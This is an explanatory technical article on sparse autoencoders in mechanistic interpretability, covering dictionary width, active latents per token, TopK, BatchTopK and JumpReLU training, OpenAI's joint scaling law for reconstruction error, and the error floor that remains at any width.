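# Sparse autoencoder width and active latents per token: how they scale together and whether a correct L0 exists

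## What are the width and the L0 of a sparse autoencoder?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, to find out which concepts a model represents at a given point in its processing. Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose its width and its L0. The width, n, is the number of entries in the dictionary. The L0 is the average number of entries that are active on a token, the word or fragment of a word that a language model processes as one unit. Researchers disagree about whether there is a correct L0.

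### Neurons and superposition

A language model turns each token into a list of d numbers, its activation vector, and transforms that list layer by layer. Where a layer has neurons, each number is the activation of one neuron. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret a layer by working out what each neuron responds to. For example, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) calls this polysemanticity and gives superposition as one hypothesised cause.

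Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a direction in activation space, and an activation vector as the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. A space of d dimensions holds only d directions at right angles to one another, but it holds far more that are almost at right angles, and their number grows exponentially with d. A network can store one feature along each of these directions, but the features then interfere: when one is present, its neighbours look slightly present too.

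*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. If only one is present, with strength t, a reading along its own direction gives t and a reading along either of the others gives −t/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, so all three strengths are recovered exactly. If all three features are present with equal strength, their vectors cancel and the activation is the same as when none is present. Superposition therefore suits features that seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks trained to store five features in two dimensions. The networks stored only two features when all five were always present, but stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

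A polysemantic neuron does not by itself prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two features at right angles can both activate the same neuron if their directions are 45 degrees from the neuron axes. With or without superposition, such features are directions that inspecting neurons one by one will miss.

### How an SAE encodes and decodes an activation

Training an SAE can find such directions without a list of concepts to search for. Researchers call each dictionary entry a latent. A latent has an encoder, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Because the layer may hold more features than dimensions, n is normally much larger than d. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, they split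 a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, who trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents at OpenAI, write the two steps as

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here x is the activation vector. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per latent and produces n scores. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, which leaves the sparse list z. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per latent, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the columns of the active latents, each multiplied by its score. The vector $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset. Training adjusts all of these to make the squared error small:

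$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2.$$

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) suggests that a model's activation at the token "Canada" might be a sum of features such as "country", "North America" and "starts with C". To use invented numbers, suppose that d = 3 and that "country" has strength 3 along (1, 0, 0), "North America" strength 2 along (0, −1, 0), and "starts with C" strength 0.5 along (0, 0, 1). The activation is then x = (3, −2, 0.5). Take an SAE with n = 6, k = 2 and no offset. Its latents point both ways along each axis, and its encoder rows equal its decoder directions.

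| Latent | Decoder direction | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | (−1, 0, 0) | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0) | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | (0, 0, −1) | −0.5 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, −1, 0) = (3, −2, 0). The squared error is 0.5² = 0.25, all of it from the missing "starts with C". With k = 1 the SAE would also lose "North America" and the error would rise to 4.25. With k = 3 it would be zero.

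An error of 0.25 is hard to interpret without a reference point. Gao and colleagues therefore report normalised MSE, the mean squared error divided by the error of a baseline that always predicts the mean activation. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the reconstruction is no better than the baseline. If the mean activation in the example were the zero vector, the baseline error on "Canada" would be 9 + 4 + 0.25 = 13.25, and the normalised error would be 0.25 / 13.25, or about 0.019. Published figures average both errors over many tokens before dividing.

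### Three ways of setting L0

Early SAEs used a ReLU encoder and added an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the activations, to the loss. The penalty reduces the number of active latents, but it also shrinks the activations of those that remain. Gao and colleagues adopted TopK partly to avoid this shrinkage. TopK also sets L0 exactly, because every token gets k latents. They acknowledge that using the same k for every token is probably not ideal, since some tokens have more to represent than others.

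BatchTopK (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*) relaxes this rule by pooling the scores of a batch of B tokens and keeping the largest B × k, so each token has k active latents only on average. For example, in a batch containing "Canada" and a comma whose activation is (0.2, 0, 1), TopK with k = 2 keeps 3 and 2 for "Canada" and 1 and 0.2 for the comma, for a total squared error of 0.25. BatchTopK keeps the four largest scores in the batch, which are 3, 2, 1 and 0.5. "Canada" now has three active latents and the comma has one, and the total error falls to 0.04.

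Bussmann and colleagues found that the number of active latents in their trained SAEs varied widely, from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. The lowest counts were mostly on the marker that opens every text, which carries little information. At an average of 32 active latents, BatchTopK reached a lower normalised MSE than TopK on both models they tried, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. After training, they replace the batch rule with one fixed threshold for all latents, which they estimate by averaging the smallest surviving activation across batches. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this keeps a token's active latents from depending on the rest of the batch.

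JumpReLU works with thresholds from the start. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give every latent its own learned threshold θ. A score above θ passes unchanged and a score below it becomes zero. Their loss adds a charge λ for each active latent:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero entries in z. In the tiny SAE, whose active latents lie at right angles, a latent with score s takes s² off the squared error, so firing lowers the loss only if s² exceeds λ. At λ = 0.2 the best threshold is about 0.45; "Canada" gets three latents, the comma gets one, and L0 is 2. At λ = 0.3 the threshold rises to about 0.55, "starts with C" drops out, and L0 is 1.5. Training has to find such thresholds by gradient descent, which is awkward because a small move of a threshold usually changes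 nothing on a given token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues get round this by estimating the gradient from the scores that fall in a narrow window around the threshold.

JumpReLU is inconvenient because nobody knows beforehand which λ gives which L0. To get approximately 16, 32 and 64 active latents on GPT-2 Small, Bussmann and colleagues had to set λ to 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 respectively. A later variant adds a loss term that penalises the distance from a target L0, but the SAE can still miss the target. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested SAEs with noise added to their scores, and the strongest noise lowered L0 to 122 when the target was 256. JumpReLU is still widely used. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released JumpReLU SAEs for all layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

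### Latents, features and toy models

A latent is something the SAE has learned, and a feature is something the language model is supposed to represent. Early papers used "feature" for both, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso keep the words apart because a latent can match no feature or mix several. In the invented example, latent 1 matched "country" exactly, but only because the example was built that way. For a real language model, we have no list of true features to compare latents with. The definition of a feature is also unsettled. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and lean towards calling a feature any property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

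Researchers don't have a list of a real model's true features, so they also study SAEs on toy models, which generate synthetic activations. (The toy models in Elhage and colleagues' "Toy Models of Superposition" are instead small trained networks.) The researcher picks a set of feature directions, decides how often and how strongly each feature fires, adds up the active ones to make each input, and trains an SAE on the result. The researcher therefore knows the true L0, the average number of features active per input. One of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy models has five features that each fire with probability 0.4, so its true L0 is 2. Researchers can also set an SAE's weights by hand to the known directions and compare trained SAEs against this ground-truth SAE.

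A toy model is only as realistic as its assumptions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's basic set-up places all features at right angles, which removes superposition, and they study overlapping features in separate experiments. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) write that synthetic studies can check an SAE against the dictionary that generated the data, while studies of language models need other evidence that a latent means what it seems to mean.

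### Why an error figure needs both numbers

Width determines how many directions an SAE has available, and L0 determines how many it can use at once. Either can limit what it reconstructs. The tiny SAE with k = 2 missed "starts with C" even though latent 5 pointed in that direction, because two stronger latents filled both places. Without latent 4, n = 5 and the two largest scores are 3 and 0.5. The SAE then recovers "starts with C" but loses "North America", because it no longer has a direction for it. The error is 4.

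A larger SAE with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active, has about $2^{362}$ possible sets of active latents. Doubling the width multiplies that number by roughly $2^{32}$, while allowing one more active latent multiplies it by about $2^{10}$. More width thus lowers the error partly by offering more combinations, even if the individual directions become no more meaningful. Gao and colleagues raise this as an objection to comparing errors across widths. Their limiting case is an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1, which could give every possible activation its own latent and would reconstruct perfectly while revealing no structure. Reconstruction also becomes trivial as k approaches d. For example, three active latents in the tiny SAE can rebuild any vector in three dimensions exactly, whatever the model's features are.

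The nominal width can also overstate how many latents an SAE uses, because many may never fire. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their latents died. They started each encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to model the remaining error. With both measures, only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE were dead.

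An SAE's reconstruction error is therefore hard to interpret without its width and L0. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* found that a code with 122 active latents reconstructed worse than one with 270, whichever latents it kept, so it had to limit its comparisons between JumpReLU SAEs to those with similar L0. Lamsiyah and colleagues also advise matching average sparsity before comparing methods. Labels on released SAEs can include both width and L0, as in "layer_12_width_16k_l0_small" from Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* collection. Gao and colleagues fitted a single formula for the error as a function of both the width n and the number of active latents k.

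Researchers usually present such results in a sparsity-reconstruction plot. They fix the width, train SAEs at several values of L0, and plot reconstruction error against L0. Each training method produces a curve, which normally slopes downwards because more active latents allow a closer fit, and the method with the lowest curve is considered best. Gao and colleagues compared TopK with other methods in this way at 32,768 latents, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU with TopK at about 131,000.

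Such a plot ranks methods at a given L0, but it does not show which L0 on a curve is best. Most researchers expect an SAE to fail if its L0 is very high, because its latents then fire on a large share of tokens. Relying on the plot assumes that any L0 below that point is equally legitimate and that the choice is a matter of preference. A lower L0 leaves fewer latents to inspect on each token but loses more of the activation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reject that assumption, arguing that an SAE with too low an L0 can get a good reconstruction score by mixing features together.

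## How does reconstruction error change when width and L0 grow together?

Reconstruction error falls when an SAE gets wider or when more latents may fire on each token, and each change makes the other more effective. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with many combinations of width and k on GPT-4 activations, then fitted a single formula with six coefficients to the resulting errors. The formula and its coefficients are the same in the 2024 paper and the revised version published at ICLR in 2025.

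### Training every SAE to convergence

The activations come from GPT-4's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds its output to. Gao and colleagues took them five-sixths of the way through the network. They wanted a layer near the end, which should contain many features, but not one so late that it specialises in predicting the next token. They cut the text into pieces of 64 tokens, centred each activation vector and scaled it to length 1 so that a few very long vectors would not dominate the error. In GPT-2 small, a much smaller model they also studied, the vector at the first position is more than ten times as long as the others at most layers.

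An SAE's error also depends on how long it trains, so Gao and colleagues trained each SAE until its error stopped improving, to within a small tolerance. They treat the error at that point as a bound on the best reconstruction their method can reach with n latents, k of them active. This error seems to be stable, since runs on GPT-2 small with different batch sizes converged to the same value, provided the other training settings suited the batch size.

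Wider SAEs need more tokens to converge. In one sweep over learning rates, SAEs with 2,048 to 65,536 latents needed between 0.6 billion and 7.9 billion tokens. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where n is the width, so doubling the width raised it by about 57%. Every token activates k latents, so the average latent fires on a fraction k/n of tokens. At fixed k, doubling the width therefore makes the average latent fire about a fifth fewer times during training. Gao and colleagues expect the $n^{0.65}$ scaling to break down at some width, because the latents would eventually get almost no signal to learn from.

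### The formula and its six coefficients

Written as powers of k and n, the fitted law is

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha}\, k^{\beta_k}\, n^{\beta_n + \gamma \ln k} + e^{\zeta}\, k^{\eta}.$$

L is the normalised MSE at convergence. The coefficients for GPT-4 are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. Gao and colleagues write "log" for the natural log. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026), which fits similar laws to SAEs at every layer of two smaller models, gives the GPT-4 law's width exponent at k = 50 as 0.181. The coefficients above reproduce that value with natural logs, but would give 0.088 with base-ten logs.

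The law is easier to read in the form that Zaher and colleagues use, which collects everything that depends on k:

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\, n^{-a(k)} + B(k),$$

with $A(k) = e^{-0.50}\, k^{0.26}$, $a(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 \ln k$ and $B(k) = e^{-1.32}\, k^{-0.085}$.

The first part, the reducible error, shrinks as a power of the width, so at a given k every doubling of n removes the same percentage of it. The power a(k) is the width exponent. The second part, B(k), is the floor. It does not depend on n, so according to the law increasing the width cannot reduce it, but it falls by about 6% with each doubling of k. Gao and colleagues added the floor because the fit was substantially worse without it, and they suspect that it reflects parts of the activations that have little structure.

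At a fixed width, the reducible error is a power of k with exponent β_k + γ ln n = 0.26 − 0.042 ln n. At 131,072 latents this exponent is −0.23, so a larger k lowers the error. A(k) grows with k because β_k is positive, but A(k) is the reducible error that the formula would give an SAE with a single latent, which is far outside the data. Similarly, β_n = −0.017 is the width exponent only at k = 1.

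γ is the most important coefficient because it is the only one that links width to k. If γ were zero, the width exponent would be 0.017 at every k, and even a thousandfold increase in width would remove only about a tenth of the reducible error. Because γ is negative, the width exponent rises by about 0.03 with each doubling of k. The table shows the consequences, calculated from the published, rounded coefficients.

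| k | Width exponent | Reducible error removed by doubling n | Growth in n that halves the reducible error | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 11% | 71-fold | 0.199 |
| 64 | 0.192 | 12% | 37-fold | 0.188 |
| 128 | 0.221 | 14% | 23-fold | 0.177 |
| 256 | 0.250 | 16% | 16-fold | 0.167 |
| 512 | 0.279 | 18% | 12-fold | 0.157 |

For an SAE with 131,072 latents and k = 32, quadrupling only the width leaves 80% of the reducible error, and quadrupling only k leaves 72%. If the two changes acted independently, quadrupling both would leave 0.80 × 0.72, or 58%. The law gives 53%, and the difference comes from the interaction term, γ.

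Gao and colleagues do not explain why γ is negative, but counting the possible sets of active latents suggests one reason. Doubling the width multiplies the number of possible sets by about 2^32 at k = 32 and by about 2^128 at k = 128, so it adds four times as many bits of information when k is four times as large. The width exponent grows much less than fourfold, from 0.16 to 0.22, so the counting argument may explain the sign of γ but does not predict its size.

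### Errors at particular widths

For an SAE with n = 131,072 and k = 32, the reducible error is 1.49 × 131,072^(−0.163) = 0.22 and the floor is 0.20. The total is 0.42, which means the SAE's error is 42% of the error from always predicting the mean activation. With k = 128 at the same width, the reducible error is 0.16 and the floor is 0.18, for a total of 0.34. The law gives the following totals at three widths, which are also calculated from rounded coefficients, not measured.

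| Latents | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Increasing the width from 131,072 to 1,048,576 latents removes a larger share of the reducible error at k = 128 (37%) than at k = 32 (29%). But the SAE with k = 128 has less reducible error to begin with, so total error falls by about 0.06 in both cases, and by slightly less at k = 128.

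The table can also be used to estimate how much extra width makes up for a smaller k. Suppose we want to match the error of the SAE with 131,072 latents and k = 128, but with only 32 latents to inspect on each token. The error floor at k = 32 is 0.199, so the reducible error has to fall to about 0.137. Solving $1.49\, n^{-0.163} = 0.137$ gives approximately 2.4 million latents, 19 times as many. A small change in the exponent changes n a lot, so varying the coefficients within their rounding ranges gives multiples from about 16 to 21.

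Lowering k from 128 to 32 without increasing the reconstruction error takes an SAE about 19 times as wide. At the convergence rate that Gao and colleagues found on GPT-4, that SAE needs almost seven times as many training tokens, and its encoder has to compute 19 times as many scores per token. Each halving of k also requires a larger increase in width than the one before. By the same calculation, matching the error at k = 64 takes about 440,000 latents, 3.4 times as many as at k = 128. Going from 64 to 32 multiplies the width by another 5.5. Going on to 16 would multiply it by a further 13, to about 31 million latents, if the scaling law still holds at such a low k.

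The fit may not hold that far. In Gao and colleagues' plot of it, k runs from 32 to 512 and the width axis is marked at 10,000 and 100,000, so the figures for a million latents or more are probably extrapolations. OpenAI also trained an SAE with 16 million latents, but lacked the computing power to train it to convergence, so it could not belong to the same series.

### Where the law stops

Gao and colleagues restrict the law to small k, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions, d. An SAE can reconstruct well by keeping the same k latents active on nearly every token. This imitates principal component analysis, which finds the k directions along which a data set varies most. If activations with d = 768 varied equally in all directions, 512 permanently active latents would bring the normalised error down to 0.33. Real activations vary far more along some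 directions than others, so the error would be lower still. When k is a large fraction of d, this solution can compete with a sparse one on error, but it is useless for interpretation because a latent that is always on does not pick out a concept.

To look for such solutions, Gao and colleagues measured how often the 768 most frequently active latents fired in each of their SAEs on GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Many latents became dense, meaning that they fired on a large share of tokens, from about k = 256, and clearly so at k = 512. The scaling trends also broke at k = 512, where the error became much less sensitive to width, although a negative γ implies that it should become more sensitive. The latents at k = 512 also looked noticeably less interpretable.

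A few dense latents are normal in otherwise sparse SAEs. Gao and colleagues repeatedly found the same ones in GPT-2 small SAEs with different training set-ups. One fires more strongly towards the end of a text and is active on about 40% of tokens. Another fires more weakly towards the end and is active on about 35%. A third responds to the first position, and a fourth, active on about 20%, responds to repetitive sequences such as lists of dates. The problem at high k is that hundreds of latents become dense.

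The k at which dense solutions appear probably depends on d, the length of the activation vector. In GPT-2 small, where d = 768, k = 256 is a third of the dimensions and k = 512 is two-thirds. The same values of k are much smaller fractions of the dimensions in Gemma 2 2B, where d = 2,304, so dense solutions would probably appear at larger k. Gao and colleagues report checking for dense solutions only in GPT-2 small, so the boundary in larger models is a guess.

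The law also fails at very small widths. The exponent of k in the reducible error, 0.26 − 0.042 ln n, is negative at ordinary widths but reaches zero at about 490 latents. Below that, the formula predicts that activating more latents raises the reducible error, but a well-trained SAE should never reconstruct worse when it may use more latents. The error floor still falls as k grows, so the predicted total error doesn't start to rise with k until the width drops to around 250 latents. OpenAI's SAEs were far wider than this, so the failure has no practical effect on GPT-4. It matters for small SAEs, such as those trained on a toy model with a few dozen features.

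### One layer of one model

The six coefficients describe TopK SAEs at a single layer of GPT-4. Other training methods follow different curves. With L0 at 128, Gao and colleagues found that error fell faster with width for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs, so the gap between them widened. At the same k, larger language models need wider SAEs to reach the same error, and SAE error falls more slowly with width. On GPT-2 small, later tokens were harder to reconstruct, and Gao and colleagues suspect that they carry more features. All their experiments used 64-token sequences, so the coefficients could well differ for long documents.

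Zaher and colleagues tested whether the law holds at other layers, using 844 JumpReLU SAEs that Google had released for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. The width exponent varied a good deal with depth. At k = 50, it started high at the first layers, fell to a low point in the middle of the network and peaked about five-sixths of the way through. OpenAI had measured an exponent of 0.181 for GPT-4 at that depth, and the peak was within about 0.03 of it.

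This agreement is less informative than it looks. Most layers had SAEs at only two widths, which is too few to estimate a floor, so Zaher and colleagues fitted a power law without one. Leaving out the floor lowers the exponent, because the fit treats error that never shrinks as error that shrinks slowly. For example, the GPT-4 law gives total errors at k = 50 of 0.48 for 16,384 latents and 0.39 for 131,072, and a power law through those two totals has an exponent of only 0.10. Measured the same way, Gemma's exponent of roughly 0.15 would be larger than GPT-4's. That difference would fit the finding that larger models scale worse, but the SAEs also differ in architecture, and Google did not train all the Gemma SAEs to convergence. The Gemma results do show that a single set of coefficients does not describe every layer, even within one model.

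### When extra width raises the error

The law assumes that an SAE has enough training data. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, trained SAEs on activations from two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, using one activation vector per photograph. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents and k = 32, and measured reconstruction error on images held out from training.

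On COCO, a set of images of varied everyday scenes, test error fell consistently as the SAEs got wider, as the law suggests. But on CUB, a set of bird photographs, it rose with width for two of the methods, BatchTopK and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size within one SAE). Klotz and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain width the SAEs overfit, because the additional latents fit peculiarities of the training images that do not recur in new ones.

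That explanation is plausible, because each photograph supplied only one training vector, while OpenAI's SAEs had billions of tokens. The same difference is a reason not to read much into the result for language models, where fresh text is plentiful. Still, the result shows that whether a wider SAE reconstructs better depends on the amount and variety of the data. Anyone who trains an SAE on a narrow data set, such as a few thousand medical records, should measure the error on held-out data before assuming that a wider SAE will reconstruct better.

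### Why a lower error at a larger width proves little

Gao and colleagues object to comparing reconstruction errors across widths, even though they fitted a law that does so. They argue that a lower prediction loss makes a language model better because people use its predictions, whereas people train an SAE for its latents and reconstruction is only a means of getting them. A wider SAE can combine its latents in more ways, and this looser information bottleneck, as Gao and colleagues call it, lowers the error whether or not the latents have improved.

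A wider autoencoder has a looser information bottleneck, which makes low reconstruction error easier to reach. "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" therefore calls it "arguably unprincipled" to choose a width by finding the lowest error possible within a computing budget, although it does fit such a curve and finds that error falls as a power of the budget, down to a floor. Training to convergence removes the influence of the budget, but the bottleneck still loosens as width grows.

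Gao and colleagues argue that improving the trade-off between sparsity and error is not always a gain, because an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 would reconstruct perfectly but reveal nothing.

No real SAE comes close to this limit. If activations with 768 dimensions were spread evenly in all directions, an SAE with k = 1 would need something like 10^180 latents to reach an error of 0.34. Real activations are not spread evenly, so the true number would be smaller, but still far beyond any SAE that could be trained. The fitted law contradicts the limit, since at k = 1 it gives a width exponent of 0.017 and an error floor of 0.27 even at infinite width. But the law summarises SAEs of trainable size with k of at least 32, so its floor should not be taken as a proof about infinite width.

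SAEs with the same reconstruction error can describe a token very differently. An SAE with 131,072 latents and k = 128 has the same predicted error, 0.34, as one with 2.4 million latents and k = 32. Naming the active latents takes about 1,460 bits in the first and about 560 bits in the second, which also has only 32 strengths to record instead of 128. By that measure the wider, sparser SAE gives the shorter description, but a shorter description need not use the language model's own features. The 32 latents might each match one feature or each stand for a frequent combination of several, and the reconstruction error would be the same in either case.

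### Changing k after training

A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest scores, so k can be changed after training. In the 2024 version of their paper, Gao and colleagues replaced k with a different value, k′, in trained SAEs. With k′ below k, reconstruction was still reasonable, and the error fell steadily as k′ approached k. The error kept falling for values slightly above k but became substantially worse beyond that, although the harm to the language model's own predictions was milder. Gao and colleagues describe this as a kind of overfitting to the k used in training.

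Additional latents can make a reconstruction worse because training sets the scores outside the top k to zero. The reconstruction error on a given token does not depend on those scores, so training does not push them towards useful values on that token. Many of them also overlap with latents that are already active. In the earlier invented example, the tiny SAE reconstructed the activation for "Canada", x = (3, −2, 0.5), as (3, −2, 0) with k = 2 and an error of 0.25. Suppose the SAE also has a seventh latent with direction (0.6, 0, −0.8). Its score on "Canada" is 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4, the third largest. At k = 2 it has no effect. At k′ = 3 it adds 1.4 × (0.6, 0, −0.8) to the reconstruction, which becomes (3.84, −2, −1.12), and the error rises from 0.25 to about 3.3. Most of the latent's score came from "country", which latent 1 had already accounted for, so the SAE counts it twice.

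Switching to a fixed threshold does not solve the problem. Gao and colleagues also replaced TopK after training with a JumpReLU rule, which keeps every score above a chosen threshold. Below the training L0, the two rules gave the same error at the same average number of active latents. Above it, the threshold did worse than TopK. SAEs with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty were more flexible and gave matching curves under both rules. Training a ReLU SAE with a weak penalty and reducing its active latents afterwards sometimes even worked better than training it with a penalty strong enough to produce the desired L0 directly.

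Multi-TopK is Gao and colleagues' remedy for TopK SAEs. It adds up the reconstruction errors at more than one value of k during training. They used

$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k),$$

so an SAE with k = 32 also has to reconstruct each activation from its 128 highest-scoring latents, with an eighth of the weight. The scores in places 33 to 128 now affect the loss, and training has a reason to make them useful. In the example, it would penalise the seventh latent for counting "country" a second time. Gao and colleagues found that this single extra term was enough to make the SAE usable at every k′ they tried. It also brought the TopK and threshold curves almost into line, so that one can let the number of active latents vary between tokens without losing accuracy.

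Such an SAE has a slightly higher error at k itself than an ordinary TopK SAE, which is a small drawback for somebody who wants to study the same latents at several levels of sparsity. The joint law, however, describes only ordinary TopK SAEs, each of which Gao and colleagues measured at the k they trained it with. Moving from the k = 32 column of the error table to the k = 128 column therefore means training a new SAE, and the first SAE's latents may not reappear in it.

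## Why does some error remain however wide the autoencoder?

In OpenAI's scaling law for GPT-4, the error floor is about 0.20 at k = 32 and 0.18 at k = 128. With a million latents, the floor makes up 56% of the predicted error at k = 32 and 64% at k = 128. Each doubling of k lowers the floor by about 6%, so halving its k = 32 value would take more than 100,000 active latents per token, far beyond the small values of k that the law describes.

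Gao and colleagues did not expect to find a floor. A language model's loss has one because even a perfect model can't fully predict text. An SAE, however, receives the same vector that it has to rebuild, and with enough latents it can rebuild any vector. Since fitting the data still required a floor, the activations must contain something whose reconstruction error falls very slowly or not at all as width grows. The main candidates are noise and curved features.

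### Unstructured noise

Gao and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some error remains at any width. They hypothesize that activations contain a spectrum of components, some more structured than others, and that error falls more slowly with width for the less structured ones. The least structured would be random noise, which has no recurring direction for a latent to match.

SAEs trained at k = 32 on random Gaussian noise with 768 dimensions had a width exponent of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on real activations of a similar size from GPT-2 small. Doubling the width therefore reduces the error by 3% on noise and 16% on real activations.

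An error component that shrinks this slowly can look constant over a limited range of widths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SAEs with 10,000 latents have an error of 0.47, of which 0.25 comes from structured components and 0.22 from noise. If each part shrinks at the rate that Gao and colleagues measured, then at 100,000 latents the structured part is 0.14 and the noise is 0.20. A power law plus a constant fitted to that range would probably count most of the noise as constant, even though the noise would fall to 0.17 at 10 million latents.

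The experiment shows that noise could bend the curve in the way seen in the GPT-4 errors. Gao and colleagues did not isolate any noise in GPT-4's activations, so the experiment does not establish that they contain it.

### What the leftover error contains

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error vectors left after subtracting SAE reconstructions from the original activations. They used SAEs that other groups had released for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations. They left out the first 200 tokens of each text, which are easier to reconstruct.

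Much of the error is predictable. A matrix fitted to predict the error vector from the activation was tested on activations not used for fitting, and it explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE.

The invented "Canada" example shows how an error can be predictable in this way. The SAE with k = 2 dropped "starts with C", which pointed along (0, 0, 1). If it dropped that feature on every token, the error would always equal the third number of the activation, so a matrix could compute it from the activation. If it dropped the feature only when two stronger features were present, no matrix could predict the error exactly. Engels and colleagues call the part a matrix can predict linear error and the remainder nonlinear error.

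The linear and nonlinear parts of the error respond differently to width. At the middle layers examined most closely, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew at fixed L0, and fell when L0 rose. Nearly all the gain from extra width therefore came from a drop in the linear error, which probably contains the features that the SAE has yet to learn.

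Engels and colleagues then extrapolated the trends at layer 20 to much larger widths, with L0 at about 60. Their curve for total error levelled off above the line for nonlinear error. If both trends continue, the remaining error consists of nonlinear error and some linear error that extra width does not remove.

Larger SAEs also did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. At layer 20, Engels and colleagues could predict a large SAE's error on each token fairly well by multiplying a small SAE's error by a constant. The prediction became less accurate as the gap in width grew. This suggests that some activations are inherently hard for SAEs, rather than that each SAE happens to lack different features.

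An SAE trained only on the nonlinear part of the error reconstructed its input less well than one trained only on the linear part, and its latents were harder to interpret. This could mean that the nonlinear part contains few undiscovered features, but it would also fit noise.

But when Engels and colleagues inserted the errors into the language model's computation, the nonlinear part worsened its predictions in proportion to its size, as did the linear part. A linear transformation of the outputs of SAEs from earlier in the network also reduced the nonlinear error, which would not happen if that error were pure noise introduced at the layer itself. Choosing the active latents more carefully after training, with an optimisation method called gradient pursuit, reduced the nonlinear error only very slightly, so poor choices by the encoder explain little of it.

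If the wide Gemma 2 SAEs were undertrained, their errors would be higher than they should be, which could make an error that is still falling with width look constant. Google trained these SAEs on 4 billion tokens at widths up to about 16,000, 8 billion at widths from 32,000 to 524,000, and 16 billion at a million. Zaher and colleagues calculate that the widest should have had about 60 billion, if convergence takes as many tokens as it did on GPT-4. Undertraining does not explain the floor for GPT-4, since OpenAI trained those SAEs to convergence.

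### Why a flat combination misses a curved surface

Engels and colleagues asked what kind of activations would produce such errors, and noted that not every feature seems to be a single direction. Engels and other co-authors had earlier found circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama, including one for the days of the week, where Sunday leads back to Monday. Researchers call such a curved set of points a feature manifold.

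Two properties of a surface affect how hard it is to reconstruct. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions you can move in without leaving it. A wire has dimension one and a sheet of paper has dimension two, even when they are bent. Its curvature at a point is how quickly it bends away from the plane that touches it there.

All reconstructions from a given set of k active latents lie in a flat space with at most k dimensions. The best flat approximation to a small patch of a curved surface is a tangent plane, and the surface deviates from that plane by an amount proportional to the curvature times the squared distance from the point of contact.

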